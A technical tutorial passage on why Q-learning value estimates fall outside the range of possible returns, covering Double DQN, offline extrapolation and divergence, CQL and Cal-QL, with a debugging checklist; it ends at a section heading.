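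They tested these predictions on a simulated robot with five actions, which received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for hitting an obstacle. Even with the best function approximator, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. One of the neural networks had linear outputs, as a DQN does, and its values often exceeded the corresponding target values by 10 or more. With five actions and γ = 0.98, the bias can add up to at most about 33ε, so it could produce an excess of 10 on its own only if ε was at least 0.3. The growth through shared weights described in the previous section may also have contributed.

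### Letting another network evaluate the action

The calculation assumes independent errors, which a network with shared weights doesn't have. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) removed this assumption in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. If *m* actions have equal true values and their errors sum to zero but aren't all zero, at least one error is positive, so the highest estimate is too high. The excess is at least √(*C*/(*m* − 1)), where *C* is the mean squared error. For four actions with a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the excess is at least 0.058.

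The source of the errors doesn't matter either. One demonstration fitted a separate polynomial to each of ten actions' exact values at a few states. Each action had a different set of fitted states, so the ten curves differed between those states even though all the actions had the same true values, and the highest curve was above the true value almost everywhere. Thrun and Schwartz had attributed overestimation to function approximators that were too inflexible to represent the values. Here a more flexible polynomial passed through every fitted point but had larger errors elsewhere, and the bias increased.

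Double Q-learning avoids the bias by using one set of estimates to choose the next action and another to supply its value. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the chosen action's error in the second set averages zero, however large its error was in the first. Double DQN, the double Q-learning variant in the previous section's table, gives the second role to the target network:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

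Van Hasselt and colleagues averaged DQN's highest estimates over test phases of 125,000 steps and compared the averages with the discounted returns of the best policy it had learned. DQN overestimated in all 49 Atari games they tested, by varying amounts. Double DQN's estimates ended much closer to the returns of its own policy. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's estimates grew so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and its scores fell as the estimates rose. Double DQN was much more stable in both games.

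These results show that the estimates were too high, but not how often they exceeded the largest possible return. They also give good evidence about the cause, because DQN and Double DQN both take the action's value from the target network and differ only in which network chooses the action. With other settings unchanged, Double DQN raised the median score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%, where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. The gains varied widely. The score in Double Dunk rose from 17% to 397%, while DQN already played Pong optimally despite slightly high estimates.

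Double DQN removes only part of the bias, because the target network shares many of the current network's errors. Each time the algorithm copies the current network's weights to the target network, the two become identical, and the method is ordinary Q-learning again until training changes the current network. For this reason, a tuned version of Double DQN copied the weights every 30,000 frames instead of every 10,000.

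Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, trained two sets of estimates in full, each using the other to evaluate the actions it chose. They call this Deep Double Q-learning and tested two designs on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game. The two sets share all hidden layers but have separate output layers in the double-head design, and share no layers in the double-network design. They measured bias as the average difference between the estimate and the actual return for every state and action in a set of test episodes.

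Double DQN overestimated the most. The double-head design overestimated slightly less in most games, and the double-network design usually underestimated. We would expect two independent sets to underestimate. If the second set's evaluations are unbiased, the average target is the true value of whichever action the first set picks, which can be below the true maximum but not above it.

Both designs scored better than Double DQN overall, but less biased estimates did not always come with better scores. The double-head design had the highest median score even though its estimates exceeded the returns by more than the double-network design's did. In a trial on 11 games, giving each set its own replay memory reduced the double-head design's overestimation without much effect on its scores, while the double-network design did badly in almost every game. Nagarajan and colleagues say they haven't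 shown that lower overestimation caused the better scores.

Each set received half as many updates as Double DQN, which might have left less time for the bias to build up. When the researchers doubled the update rate to match, both designs still overestimated no more than Double DQN in nearly all of the 11 games. However, the double-network design's estimates for BattleZone diverged downwards, so preventing overestimation does not by itself prevent divergence.

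To check our own network for this bias, we can train a second copy from different initial weights on different data. For each next state in a batch, we take the first network's highest estimate and subtract the second network's estimate for the same action. If both networks have learned about equally well, the average difference indicates how much the maximum adds to the targets. (TD3 and soft actor-critic usually train two critics already, and use the lower of the two estimates in the target.)

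### Actions that the data never test

An offline agent never tries the actions it overrates, so its errors for unseen actions go uncorrected. The more the network overrates an unseen action, the more likely the maximum over Q-values is to select it.

Suppose a game has results of ±1 and a state with 18 legal actions, each with a true value of 0.5. The data contain only one of these actions, and the network has learned its value exactly. The other 17 estimates have independent errors between −1 and 1. By the formula above, the highest of them is 0.89 too high on average, so the expected maximum is about 1.39, above the highest possible return of 1. The accurate estimate has almost no influence on the target. For continuous actions, an actor trained to choose actions with high Q-values has the same effect as the maximum.

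In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) call such errors extrapolation errors. They credit *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) with a similar observation. They trained policies on recorded Atari games, then ran them in nine games and measured how far the estimates exceeded the actual returns. Double DQN still overestimated severely, and the error grew as they reduced the amount of data.

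They then replaced the maximum in the target with the estimate for the action the recorded agent took next, so training never used an unseen action. This made overestimation drastically smaller at every dataset size. The two methods scored about equally well with all the data, but the version without the maximum did considerably better with small subsets.

Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is the main cause of overestimation in offline learning, rather than the ordinary bias of a maximum. Double DQN's failure is weak support for this, because Double DQN removes only part of the ordinary bias even when the agent can collect its own data. The effect of dataset size is stronger evidence, although smaller datasets also make the estimates for recorded actions less accurate. For a particular dataset, we can separate the two causes by counting how many targets use an unseen action.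 If most of the targets above the range use one, a second network trained on the same data may not help much, since the data doesn't correct its estimates for those actions either. Some offline methods instead add a penalty that lowers the estimates for unseen actions.

### A proof that the estimates can grow without limit

Gulcehre and colleagues also prove that offline Q-learning can diverge to infinity even if the data contain every transition on the optimal path. Their example has four states and three actions. In the starting state, action 0 ends the episode with a reward of 1, the only reward in the task. Action 1 leads instead to a second state, and from there action 2 leads to a third. Every true value in the second and third states is therefore 0.

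The data consist of one copy of each of these three transitions. Nothing in the data starts from the third state. The network is built so that its estimates are as follows:

- For action 0 in the starting state, the estimate is a weight *u*<sub>1</sub>.
- For action 1 in the starting state, it is a weight *u*<sub>2</sub>.
- For every action in the second state, it is a weight *w*.
- For every action in the third state, it is β*w*, where β is a constant greater than 1/γ.

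Each transition trains only one weight. The first moves *u*<sub>1</sub> towards 1, which is correct. The second moves *u*<sub>2</sub> towards γ*w*. The third moves *w* towards γβ*w*, which is further from zero than *w* because γβ is greater than 1. With step size α, each update on this transition gives

$$w \;\leftarrow\; \big[1+\alpha(\gamma\beta-1)\big]\,w$$

so *w* grows without limit if it starts above zero, and *u*<sub>2</sub> follows it. Momentum or an optimiser such as Adam doesn't prevent this, because neither changes the direction of the updates.

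With β = 2, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, *w* grows by 9.8% per update, as in the two-state example. If *w* starts at 0.1 and the other two weights start at 0, then after 32 updates on all three transitions, *u*<sub>1</sub> is 0.97 and *u*<sub>2</sub> is 0.99. From then on the agent prefers action 1, which never leads to a reward, although the data contain the rewarded action and the network has learned its value almost exactly.

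The proof assumes that *w* starts above zero. If it starts below zero, *w* and *u*<sub>2</sub> go towards minus infinity by the same formula, but the agent then makes the right choice because *u*<sub>1</sub> still approaches 1. The maximum doesn't affect either outcome, since all actions in the second state have the same estimate, and so do all actions in the third. *w* and *u*<sub>2</sub> diverge because the data never correct the third state's estimate. If the network could give each action in that state a different estimate, the maximum would tend to be one with a positive error, which would make upward divergence more likely.

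The example shows only that divergence is possible. Gulcehre and colleagues chose the features and fixed most of the weights to make the calculation tractable, and they make no claim about how often divergence happens in practice.

### Predicting divergence from gradient products

In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue and colleagues derive a test for predicting whether the estimates will diverge on a real dataset. It is based on the gradient products that the previous section used to check a single transition, but it covers all transitions together.

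Let *u* be the list of differences between estimate and target, one for each transition. Let X be the recorded state-action pairs, and let X* be the next states, each paired with its highest-rated action. G(X, X) is the table of gradient products among the recorded pairs, and G(X*, X) is the table of products between the next pairs and the recorded ones. With a very small learning rate η, one update on all the data gives

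$$u_{t+1} = (I+\eta A)\,u_t, \qquad A = \gamma\,G(X^*,X) - G(X,X)$$

Here multiplying by *I* leaves the list unchanged, and multiplying by ηA gives the change made by one update. An eigenvalue of A is a number λ for which some pattern of differences keeps its shape and is multiplied by 1 + ηλ in each update. If the largest eigenvalue is positive, its pattern grows and the estimates diverge. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM.

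In Gulcehre and colleagues' example, each recorded pair has its own weight, so G(X, X) has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&0\\0&-1&\gamma\\0&0&\gamma\beta-1\end{pmatrix}$$

All entries below the diagonal are zero, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries: −1, −1 and γβ − 1. With β = 2 and γ = 0.99, the last one is 0.98, which matches the growth of 9.8% per update at a step size of 0.1. Neither the proof nor the eigenvalue shows whether the estimates will move up or down.

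In a real network, the gradient products and the highest-rated action both change during training, and the theory applies only once they have settled. In tests on recorded data from simulated robots, both eventually settled, although the researchers don't know why. The highest-rated actions always moved to the edge of the allowed range, as we would expect from straight-line extrapolation. When the researchers varied the discount factor, the estimates eventually exceeded one million in exactly the runs that had a positive eigenvalue.

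Yue and colleagues also predict how the estimates grow, which depends on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent and a two-layer network, the reciprocal of the error falls linearly to zero, so the error becomes infinite at a definite step. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 of one run reached zero at step 605, and the run collapsed at that point. With Adam, the estimates grow roughly as a power of the number of steps, with an exponent equal to the number of layers. The three-layer networks in the tests followed this rule, so doubling the number of steps multiplied the estimates by about eight.

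The forecast of step 605 gave only about 100 steps' warning. The full table has one row and one column for each transition in the dataset, so in practice we would compute the eigenvalue for a sample of transitions. A positive eigenvalue is a reason to examine the run closely, but the analysis leaves out target networks and policy constraints, which most offline methods use and which may change the outcome.

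### A loop that positive rewards start

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a source of upward errors that doesn't require random noise or missing data. It arises in networks like DQN, where all actions share the early layers but each has its own output.

Suppose the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives a positive reward, and reaches a similar state *s′*. The loop has three steps:

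1. The reward raises the estimate for *a* in *s*. Because the two states look alike to the network, the estimate for *a* in *s′* rises too, while the estimates for other actions change much less.
2. After enough repetitions, *a* has the highest estimate in *s′*, whether or not it is the best action there.
3. The target for *a* in *s* is then the reward plus γ times the raised estimate for *a* in *s′*, so the next update raises both again.

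If the two estimates stay equal, each full round replaces Q with r + γQ. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, an estimate that starts at 0 goes to 1, 1.99 and 2.97, and reaches about 63 after 100 rounds. The increase shrinks each time, because discounting removes 1% of an ever larger number. It stops when the loss equals the reward, which happens at

$$Q = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

or 100 in this example, even if the game pays the reward only once.

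Chen and colleagues link the loop to positive rewards because, with a reward of zero, the target is γ times the estimate, so a positive estimate shrinks a little in each round. By the same reasoning, a negative reward would break the loop. It would lower the estimate for *a* in both states, and the maximum in *s′* would move to another action.

If *r* is the largest reward in the task, the ceiling equals the upper end of the general return range, so a range check based on r<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ) would never detect this loop. A limit based on how often the game can give a reward would detect it.

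The ceiling also depends on the two estimates staying equal. If the estimate in *s′* is *k* times the one in *s*, the estimate in *s* settles at r/(1 − γk) instead. With γ = 0.99, a *k* of 1.005 raises the ceiling from 100 to 198, and a *k* of 1.01 raises it to 10,000. If *k* is 1/γ or more, the estimates grow without limit, as in the two-state example. Chen and colleagues describe their case as idealised, and in a real network *k* could be above or below 1/γ.

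Their evidence comes from the Atari game Alien, which has 18 actions. In batches of 32 transitions, they counted how often the highest-rated action in the next state was the action the agent had just taken. Random choice would give about 1.8 per batch, and the count stayed well above that throughout training. But repeating an action is often correct in Alien, for example when moving along a corridor. A better test would be to count these repeats separately for transitions with and without a reward, and to compare the estimates for the repeated actions with actual returns.

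Chen and colleagues block the loop by leaving the action just taken out of the maximum after a positive reward. This makes the target too low whenever repeating that action is best. They also cap the targets.

In a board game that gives a reward only at the end, the loop can start only if the program mistakenly bootstraps from the finished board. The winning move's estimate could then drift towards 5 at γ = 0.8, and towards 100 at γ = 0.99. If a board game network's highest predictions are for winning moves and are well above 1, we should therefore check the code that handles the end of the game before we look for a bias from taking the maximum.

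## Predictions below the lowest possible return

A tic-tac-toe move with an estimate of +7 can mislead the agent and raise the targets for earlier moves. An estimate of −7 usually does neither, because the agent avoids that move and the maximum in the target ignores it. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that overestimates are more likely than underestimates to spread through greedy action selection. But the agent also collects no evidence about a move it avoids, so an estimate can stay far below the lowest possible return throughout training while the agent plays well.

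### Why low errors last but seldom spread

Suppose a position has three legal moves with true values of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. If the network predicts −7 for the worst move, the maximum is still 0.5 and no target changes. If it predicts −7 for the best move instead, the maximum falls to 0.3. The target for the previous move is too low by about 0.2, although the error was 7.5. As long as the other estimates are accurate, one underestimate can lower a target by at most the difference between the values of the best and second-best moves.

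An estimate that is too low also takes longer to correct than one that is too high. With 18 actions and a 10% chance of a random choice, an agent tries an action it rates low about once in 180 visits to the state. It takes the action it rates highest in about nine visits out of ten, so it soon gets the data to correct an overestimate. If errors are equally common in both directions, most of the outliers that remain among the legal moves will therefore be low. The tic-tac-toe network's range of −7 to 4 fits this pattern, but it includes illegal moves, which the agent never tries whether their estimates are high or low.

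A low error does spread in three situations:

- All the available actions have low estimates. The maximum of −9, −7 and −6 is −6.
- Only one action is available, as when the first player fills the last square in tic-tac-toe. The two-state example, whose estimates could grow downwards as fast as upwards, also had one action per state.
- The target doesn't take a maximum. In an actor-critic method it uses the actor's choice, and in some offline methods the next recorded action. If the target averages over the policy's choices, an action with a probability of 0.01 and an estimate of −100 lowers it by about 1.

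These exceptions follow from the formulas for the targets, not from an experiment. They provide a test for ordinary Q-learning. If at least one next action in the maximum has an estimate in range, the one-step check shows that the target cannot be below the range, although another action's high estimate can still push it above. If the target is below the range anyway, the fault must be in the rewards, the treatment of endings or our calculation of the range.

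### Losses that bootstrap from a finished game

If a program doesn't treat final transitions separately, the final target in a lost game is −1 plus γ times the network's highest output for the finished board, instead of just −1.

No target corrects that output, but it changes as the estimates for similar boards change. The board just before the losing move is very similar. If the network gives both boards the same value Q, each round of training replaces Q with −1 + γQ. Q then converges to −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99.

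The drift is usually weaker in practice because the target uses the network's highest output for the finished board, so one output near zero keeps the target near −1. If the highest output is *k* times the losing move's estimate, that estimate settles at −1/(1 − γk). With γ = 0.99, this is about −2.0 for *k* = 0.5 and −9.2 for *k* = 0.9. With γ = 0.8, the fault can lower an estimate to −7 only if the highest output for the finished board is even lower than the losing move's estimate.

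Estimates for wins drift upwards more easily, since a single high output is enough. We would therefore expect estimates beyond both ends of the range, furthest beyond it on the last move of a game and less so on each earlier move. To confirm the fault, we check whether the target equals the reward, as it should, in each stored transition that ends a game.

A table that starts at zero hides this mistake, because the entries for finished boards stay at zero and add nothing to the target. So when we use a table to test the code, we should start it at a nonzero number.

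In a task with a penalty at every step, the same fault can remove the agent's incentive to finish. In Mountain Car, the target for reaching the flag would be −1 plus a discounted estimate, as for any other step. If the network generalises from ordinary positions to the flag, all values tend towards −100 and the differences between actions shrink.

### Actions that training no longer touches

In a DQN, training the estimate for a legal move can also change the estimate for an illegal move, even through a single shared hidden unit. Suppose the unit's output is 4. The estimate for a legal move is 0.3 times this output minus 1.2, and the estimate for an occupied square is 2 times the output minus 8, so both are 0. Training then lowers the legal move's estimate to −0.9 by reducing the unit's output to 1. This also lowers the occupied square's estimate to −6, although the program never trained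 that estimate.

These numbers are invented. Real training would also change the legal move's own weights, which would reduce the side effect. The direction of the side effect depends on the signs of the weights. For example, if the occupied square's estimate were −2 times the output plus 8, it would rise to +6.

The same can happen to a legal move that the agent stops trying. The tic-tac-toe network trained on at most its latest 10,000 transitions. The second player makes at most four moves per game, so replacing a full memory takes at least 2,500 games. If the agent doesn't try a move during that time, no example of it remains, and its estimate changes only as a side effect of training on other examples. An upward drift ends when the estimate becomes the highest in its position, because the agent then tries the move. A downward drift doesn't lead the agent to try the move, so only random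 exploration can stop it.

In the logs, the lowest estimate over all actions falls below the range of possible returns, while the targets and the lowest estimate over the stored actions stay inside it. We can ignore the errors if they affect only illegal moves and the program excludes those moves wherever it chooses or compares actions. If the estimate for a legal move is too low, we can force the agent to play that move in tests and use the returns to tell whether it has abandoned a good move or a bad one.

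### Taking the lower of two critics

The minimum of two critics, which TD3 and soft actor-critic use in their targets, offsets the tendency of an actor to find overrated actions. If there is nothing to offset, the target is too low. Let X and Y be the two critics' errors for the same action. Their minimum is

$$\min(X,Y)=\frac{X+Y}{2}-\frac{|X-Y|}{2}$$

Suppose the errors X and Y are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Their minimum is (X + Y)/2 − |X − Y|/2. The first term averages zero. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of √2 σ, so |X − Y| averages 2σ/√π. The minimum is therefore too low by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, on average.

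If the same bias recurs at every step, it accumulates in the same way as the bias of a maximum. Ren and colleagues prove that a recurring bias acts as an extra reward: the values at which learning settles are the optimal values of a task whose rewards include the bias. A penalty of 0.56σ at every later step of an endless task adds up to

$$-\frac{0.56\,\gamma\,\sigma}{1-\gamma}\approx -56\,\sigma \quad\text{at } \gamma=0.99$$

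Q-values can also fall below the lowest possible return in a much shorter task. If an agent loses a game on its thirtieth move, with γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.05, the true value of its first move is about −0.75, but 29 bootstrapped targets lower the estimate to about −1.45.

The total of −56σ is a worst case, because the two critics usually learn from the same transitions and targets and so share many of their errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the bias falls to about 0.18σ per step and 18σ in total. We can measure the bias by recording half the absolute difference between the two critics for the actions used in the targets, which is how far the minimum lies below their average. If this gap averages 0.01, the minimum can account for a shortfall of about 1 at γ = 0.99, but not 50.

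### Why double Q-learning can be far too low but still in range

Double Q-learning also tends to underestimate the best action, but for a different reason. Ren and colleagues prove that if the errors in the two sets of estimates are independent and average zero, every value learning can converge to is the true value of some policy. That policy chooses partly at random, because errors sometimes make a worse action look best. Its value can be far below the optimum but not below the lowest possible return.

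The example has two states and γ = 0.99. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 1.1 and stays there, while the other gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state. The second state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The best policy stays in the first state, so that state has a value of 110. The second state has a value of 100. Each estimate has a random error between −1 and 1.

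Once the agent has learned the value of 110, staying looks better by 10, and an error of 1 is too small to change its choice. But if it currently values the first state at 100.16, staying looks better by only 0.26, and the errors make it choose to stay only 62% of the time. The true value of a policy that stays that often is also 100.16, so on average the updates leave the estimate unchanged. In a thousand simulated runs with a table, normally distributed errors and a starting value of 100, nearly a third had not found the optimal solution after 200,000 iterations. Every return in this task lies between 100 and 110, so these runs were stuck at values that were wrong but within the range of possible returns.

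Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, measured the difference between the highest estimate at the start of an episode and the optimal value. In CartPole, an agent receives 1 for every step on which it keeps a pole upright, for up to 200 steps. With γ = 0.999, the optimal value is about 181, which is also the highest possible return. An ordinary DQN's estimate was 1,459 too high, or about nine times the highest possible return. Double DQN's estimate was 132 too low, but at about 49 it was still a possible return, which an agent would get if it dropped the pole after about 50 steps.

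Yet both agents performed about equally well. In blackjack, an error of only 0.08 had a larger effect. With estimates that low, the double Q-learning agent tended to keep its hand when it should have drawn another card, and it earned less than ordinary Q-learning did with the modified settings in the same study. An underestimate is harmful if it changes the order of the actions, whatever its size. (Both comparisons use the optimal value, so part of each shortfall may reflect weaker play by the agent.)

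Estimates below the range therefore need a different explanation in a double Q-learning agent. Growth through shared weights is one possible explanation for the BattleZone trial, where the estimates of two separate networks diverged downwards. The proof doesn't cover such growth, because it treats the errors as independent noise with an average of zero.

### Penalties that lower the values on purpose

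*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduces conservative Q-learning (CQL), the best-known offline method that deliberately lowers estimates. CQL penalizes the estimates for actions that the current policy prefers.

In a table, we can calculate the effect exactly. Let μ(a | s) be the probability of each action under the penalty, which usually follows the current policy, and let π<sub>β</sub>(a | s) be its share of the recorded actions in that state. In its simplest version, CQL minimises the following loss for each state, where α is the strength of the penalty and not a learning rate:

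$$\alpha\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\;+\;\frac12\sum_a \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\big[Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big]^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each Q(s, a) is zero:

$$\alpha\,\mu(a\mid s)+\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\big[Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big]=0$$

Solving for the new value gives

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\,\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}$$

Suppose α is 5 and an action makes up 1% of the data, but the policy takes it half the time. The penalty term is then −5 × 0.5/0.01 = −250. A single update can put the action's value 250 below its target in a game where the worst result is −1. If the action never appears in the data, nothing balances the penalty, and the value falls without limit.

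A second version also raises the estimates for recorded actions, which changes the term to −α(μ/π<sub>β</sub> − 1). The rare action's value is now 245 below its target. If there is only one other action, it makes up the remaining 99% of the data and the policy takes it the other half of the time. Its value is then about 2.5 above its target, and the average over the policy's choices is about 121 too low. If the policy chooses actions in the same proportions as the data, the two parts of the penalty cancel and the values don't change.

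The version that Kumar and colleagues use in most of their experiments replaces the fixed probabilities μ with a function of the estimates themselves:

$$\alpha\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\sum_a\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The penalty's derivative with respect to Q(s, a) is α(p(a) − π<sub>β</sub>(a | s)), where p(a) is e<sup>Q(s,a)</sup> divided by its sum over all actions. As an estimate falls, p(a) shrinks and the downward push weakens. In the example with two actions, if both targets stay at 0, the rare action's estimate settles at about −4 instead of −245.

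The log-sum-exp penalty keeps lowering the value of an action that never appears in the data, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Suppose the other action's value stays at 0 and we update a table with a step size of 0.01. After 10,000 updates, the log-sum-exp penalty has lowered the unseen action's value from 0 to about −6, while the penalty with a fixed μ of 0.5 has lowered it to −250. So if a CQL critic's estimates are hundreds below the range, we should check which version of the penalty the code uses and how large α is. Some implementations, including the original one for continuous actions, adjust α automatically during training.

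In the logs, a conservative penalty produces a wide gap between the Q-values of recorded actions and those of actions chosen by the policy or sampled at random. The estimates for recorded actions may be close to the returns or too high. They can also fall, because low estimates enter the targets when the policy still chooses penalised actions. If the average penalty of 121 recurred at every step with γ = 0.99, it would add up to about 12,000.

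### The case for deliberate pessimism

CQL's main guarantee is that its average estimate over the policy's own choices is no higher than the policy's true value, provided that α is large enough to cover the uncertainty from limited data. With more data, a smaller α is enough. CQL does not aim for accurate Q-values, and individual estimates may still be too high, especially for common actions. The proofs cover tables, linear estimates and some neural networks under idealised conditions, and Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work.

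They checked the guarantee on recorded data from a simulated hopping robot by subtracting the policy's actual discounted return from its predicted value:

| Dataset | CQL, log-sum-exp | CQL, simplest version | Lower of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | +3.7 million | +24,000 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +15 million | +2,500 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | +26 trillion | +885,000 |

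Both CQL versions underestimated returns on all three datasets, the log-sum-exp version by much less. The ensembles, which had no penalty, overestimated them enormously. If the errors were independent, the lowest of 20 estimates should be about 1.9σ too low at each step. The overestimation suggests that critics trained on the same recorded data make similar errors for unseen actions, so even the lowest estimate is too high. These averages don't show how many of CQL's individual estimates were below the return range.

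The argument for accepting such errors is that overestimates do more harm than underestimates in offline training. If the network overestimates the value of an unseen action, the policy will choose it, and the data contain no outcome that could correct the mistake. An underestimate keeps the policy on recorded actions, though it may miss a better one. In effect, CQL maximises the return estimated from the data minus a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour.

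Atari scores partly support this. When Kumar and colleagues trained on 1% of a DQN agent's recorded experience, CQL scored 14,012 in Q*bert, compared with 384 for the better of two methods without the penalty. CQL also had the highest scores in the other four games. With 10% of the data, it led in only three of the five, so its advantage depends on how much the data leave uncovered.

The penalty can also be stronger than necessary. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (Shimizu, Levine and colleagues, 2024) argues that CQL lowers estimates even near the recorded actions, where a network can interpolate well. The paper's method penalises only actions that are far from the data. A second network learns to reproduce the recorded actions, and an action counts as far away if this network's error on it is above average. For linear estimates and a suitable penalty strength, the paper proves that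 the method's state values lie between CQL's and the true ones. Its guarantee for individual actions assumes that errors near the data are small, which is not certain for a neural network.

The method averaged 80.3 on 15 datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots, compared with 70.4 for CQL. Without any penalty, its score on one of the running datasets fell from 98.8 to 13.4. Weaker pessimism can therefore work better than CQL's, but removing it altogether can lower scores sharply. Shimizu and colleagues don't report how the estimates compared with returns, so the experiments don't show how much more accurate the method's values were.

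### What low values cost when the agent starts to act

Low estimates become a problem when an agent trained on recorded data begins to collect its own. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained CQL on recordings of a simulated robot that picks up objects, with a reward only for success. The average Q-value during offline training was far below the true value. When online training began, the Q-values jumped towards the true range and the success rate dropped. The success rate recovered while the Q-values adjusted.

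New data can damage a good policy. Suppose the policy's usual action in some state is worth 0.6 but is estimated at −30, and this is the highest estimate in that state. While exploring, the agent tries another action, which ends the attempt with a reward of 0. The target for that action is 0, so its estimate rises far above −30, and the agent begins to prefer a failure to an action that usually succeeds. The low estimates did no harm offline because they were all low together, but one accurate estimate among them is enough to change which action ranks highest.

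Cal-QL prevents this by limiting how far the penalty can push. It changes the first part of CQL's penalty to

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V_{\text{ref}}(s)\big)\big]$$

where V<sub>ref</sub>(s) is the value of a reference policy, normally the one that produced the data. The observed return from *s* to the end of the recorded attempt can serve as an estimate. Once Q(s, a) is below V<sub>ref</sub>(s), the maximum is a constant, so the penalty stops pushing that estimate down. The limit applies only to the penalty. Bootstrapping and shared weights can still lower the estimate further, and with a neural network Nakamoto and colleagues claim only that the condition holds on average over the states in the data.

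On 11 tasks, CQL and Cal-QL had almost the same average score before online training, 42 and 44 out of 100. After online training, CQL averaged 71 and Cal-QL 90. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, CQL fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. Since Cal-QL differs from CQL in only one term of the loss, these results are good evidence that the low values caused much of the damage. When the penalty was removed entirely at the start of online training, CQL's average score fell from 42 to 29.

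The problem is worst with narrow data. Nakamoto and colleagues compared two datasets for a simulated ant in a maze, one varied and one in which a scripted controller always followed the same route. With the varied data, CQL and Cal-QL had similar Q-values and scores, and the limit almost never took effect. With the single route, CQL's values were much lower, and its performance dropped at the start of online training and did not recover.

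*Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2024) reports the same loss of an initial policy with CQL and adopts Cal-QL's correction. It also freezes the policy for the first 200 online episodes and updates only the value estimates, which gives them time to adjust before they can change the agent's behaviour. Half of each batch initially comes from the recorded data, and this share falls to zero over 3,000 episodes.

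Correcting the penalty does not remove other causes of low Q-values. *SCQ* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps Cal-QL's limit but replaces soft actor-critic's entropy bonus, which can be negative for continuous actions, with one that is always positive. On three robot-hand tasks that began with a single successful demonstration, removing only the negative contributions raised the average success rate over training from 0.485 to 0.532, and SCQ's own bonus raised it to 0.581. The paper doesn't compare Q-values with actual returns, so these gains don't show how much underestimation the change removed.

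The same study is less favourable to Cal-QL. In a separate ablation on three hand tasks, removing the limit from SCQ lowered the average success rate over training only from 0.58 to 0.56, well within the variation between runs. Cal-QL scored zero on all three datasets from a simulated kitchen, where Nakamoto and colleagues had reported final scores of 68 to 80. Wu and colleagues suggest that Cal-QL scored zero because its critic lacked LayerNorm. That can't be the whole explanation, since Nakamoto and colleagues got their kitchen scores without LayerNorm and added it only for a separate experiment with more frequent updates. Their scores gave credit for each of four kitchen subtasks, and Wu and colleagues may also have scored the task differently.

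## Ways to keep estimates in range, and what each costs

Clipping targets to the range of possible returns can hide a bug, because it makes impossible predictions rarer without fixing their cause. Suppose a board-game program wrongly bootstraps from finished games, and we clip every target to the interval from −1 to 1. The agent loses a game, and the network's highest output for the finished board is 0.6. With γ = 0.99, the target for the losing move is −1 + 0.99 × 0.6 ≈ −0.41. This is inside the interval, so clipping doesn't change it, and the network learns that the move is less than half as bad as it really is.

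We should therefore look for mistakes before we restrict anything. This order puts the quick and conclusive checks first:

1. Range: recalculate it for the rewards, discount factor and time-limit rule that the code actually uses, and include any entropy bonus.
2. Reward scale: print the smallest and largest stored rewards and count how many are not zero. If the code normalises rewards, use the numbers after normalisation.
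3. Final states: confirm that the target equals the reward in every stored transition that ends an episode.
4. Action masks: confirm that the program excludes illegal actions from the maximum in the target, and not only when it acts.
5. Step size: make one update on a copy of the network with fixed targets, and see whether any estimate passes its target.
6. Method: only now change how the program computes targets or outputs.

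The first four checks need only the code and some stored transitions, so they can be run without training the network. If they all pass, the pattern of impossible values often points to the cause.

| What the logs contain | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates and actual returns both beyond the calculated limit | The range doesn't match the code's rewards | Recalculate the range |
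| Values beyond both ends, furthest on the last move | Targets that bootstrap from finished states | Use the reward alone as the final target |
| Only illegal actions out of range | Side effects of shared weights | Mask these actions in choices and targets |
| Targets in range, rarely tried legal actions out of range | Extrapolation | Try those actions; offline, keep the policy near the data |
| Estimates that jump past fixed targets | Large steps or momentum | Smaller steps or larger batches |
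| Targets and estimates that grow together | Bootstrapping through shared weights | Longer returns, feature normalisation |
| Estimates too high where many actions are almost equal | Maximum over noisy estimates | Double estimator |
| Estimates too low, wide gap between two critics | Minimum of the two critics | Average them, or use one |
| Offline estimates far too low for unrecorded actions | Conservative penalty | Weaken or limit the penalty |

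### Clipping the targets

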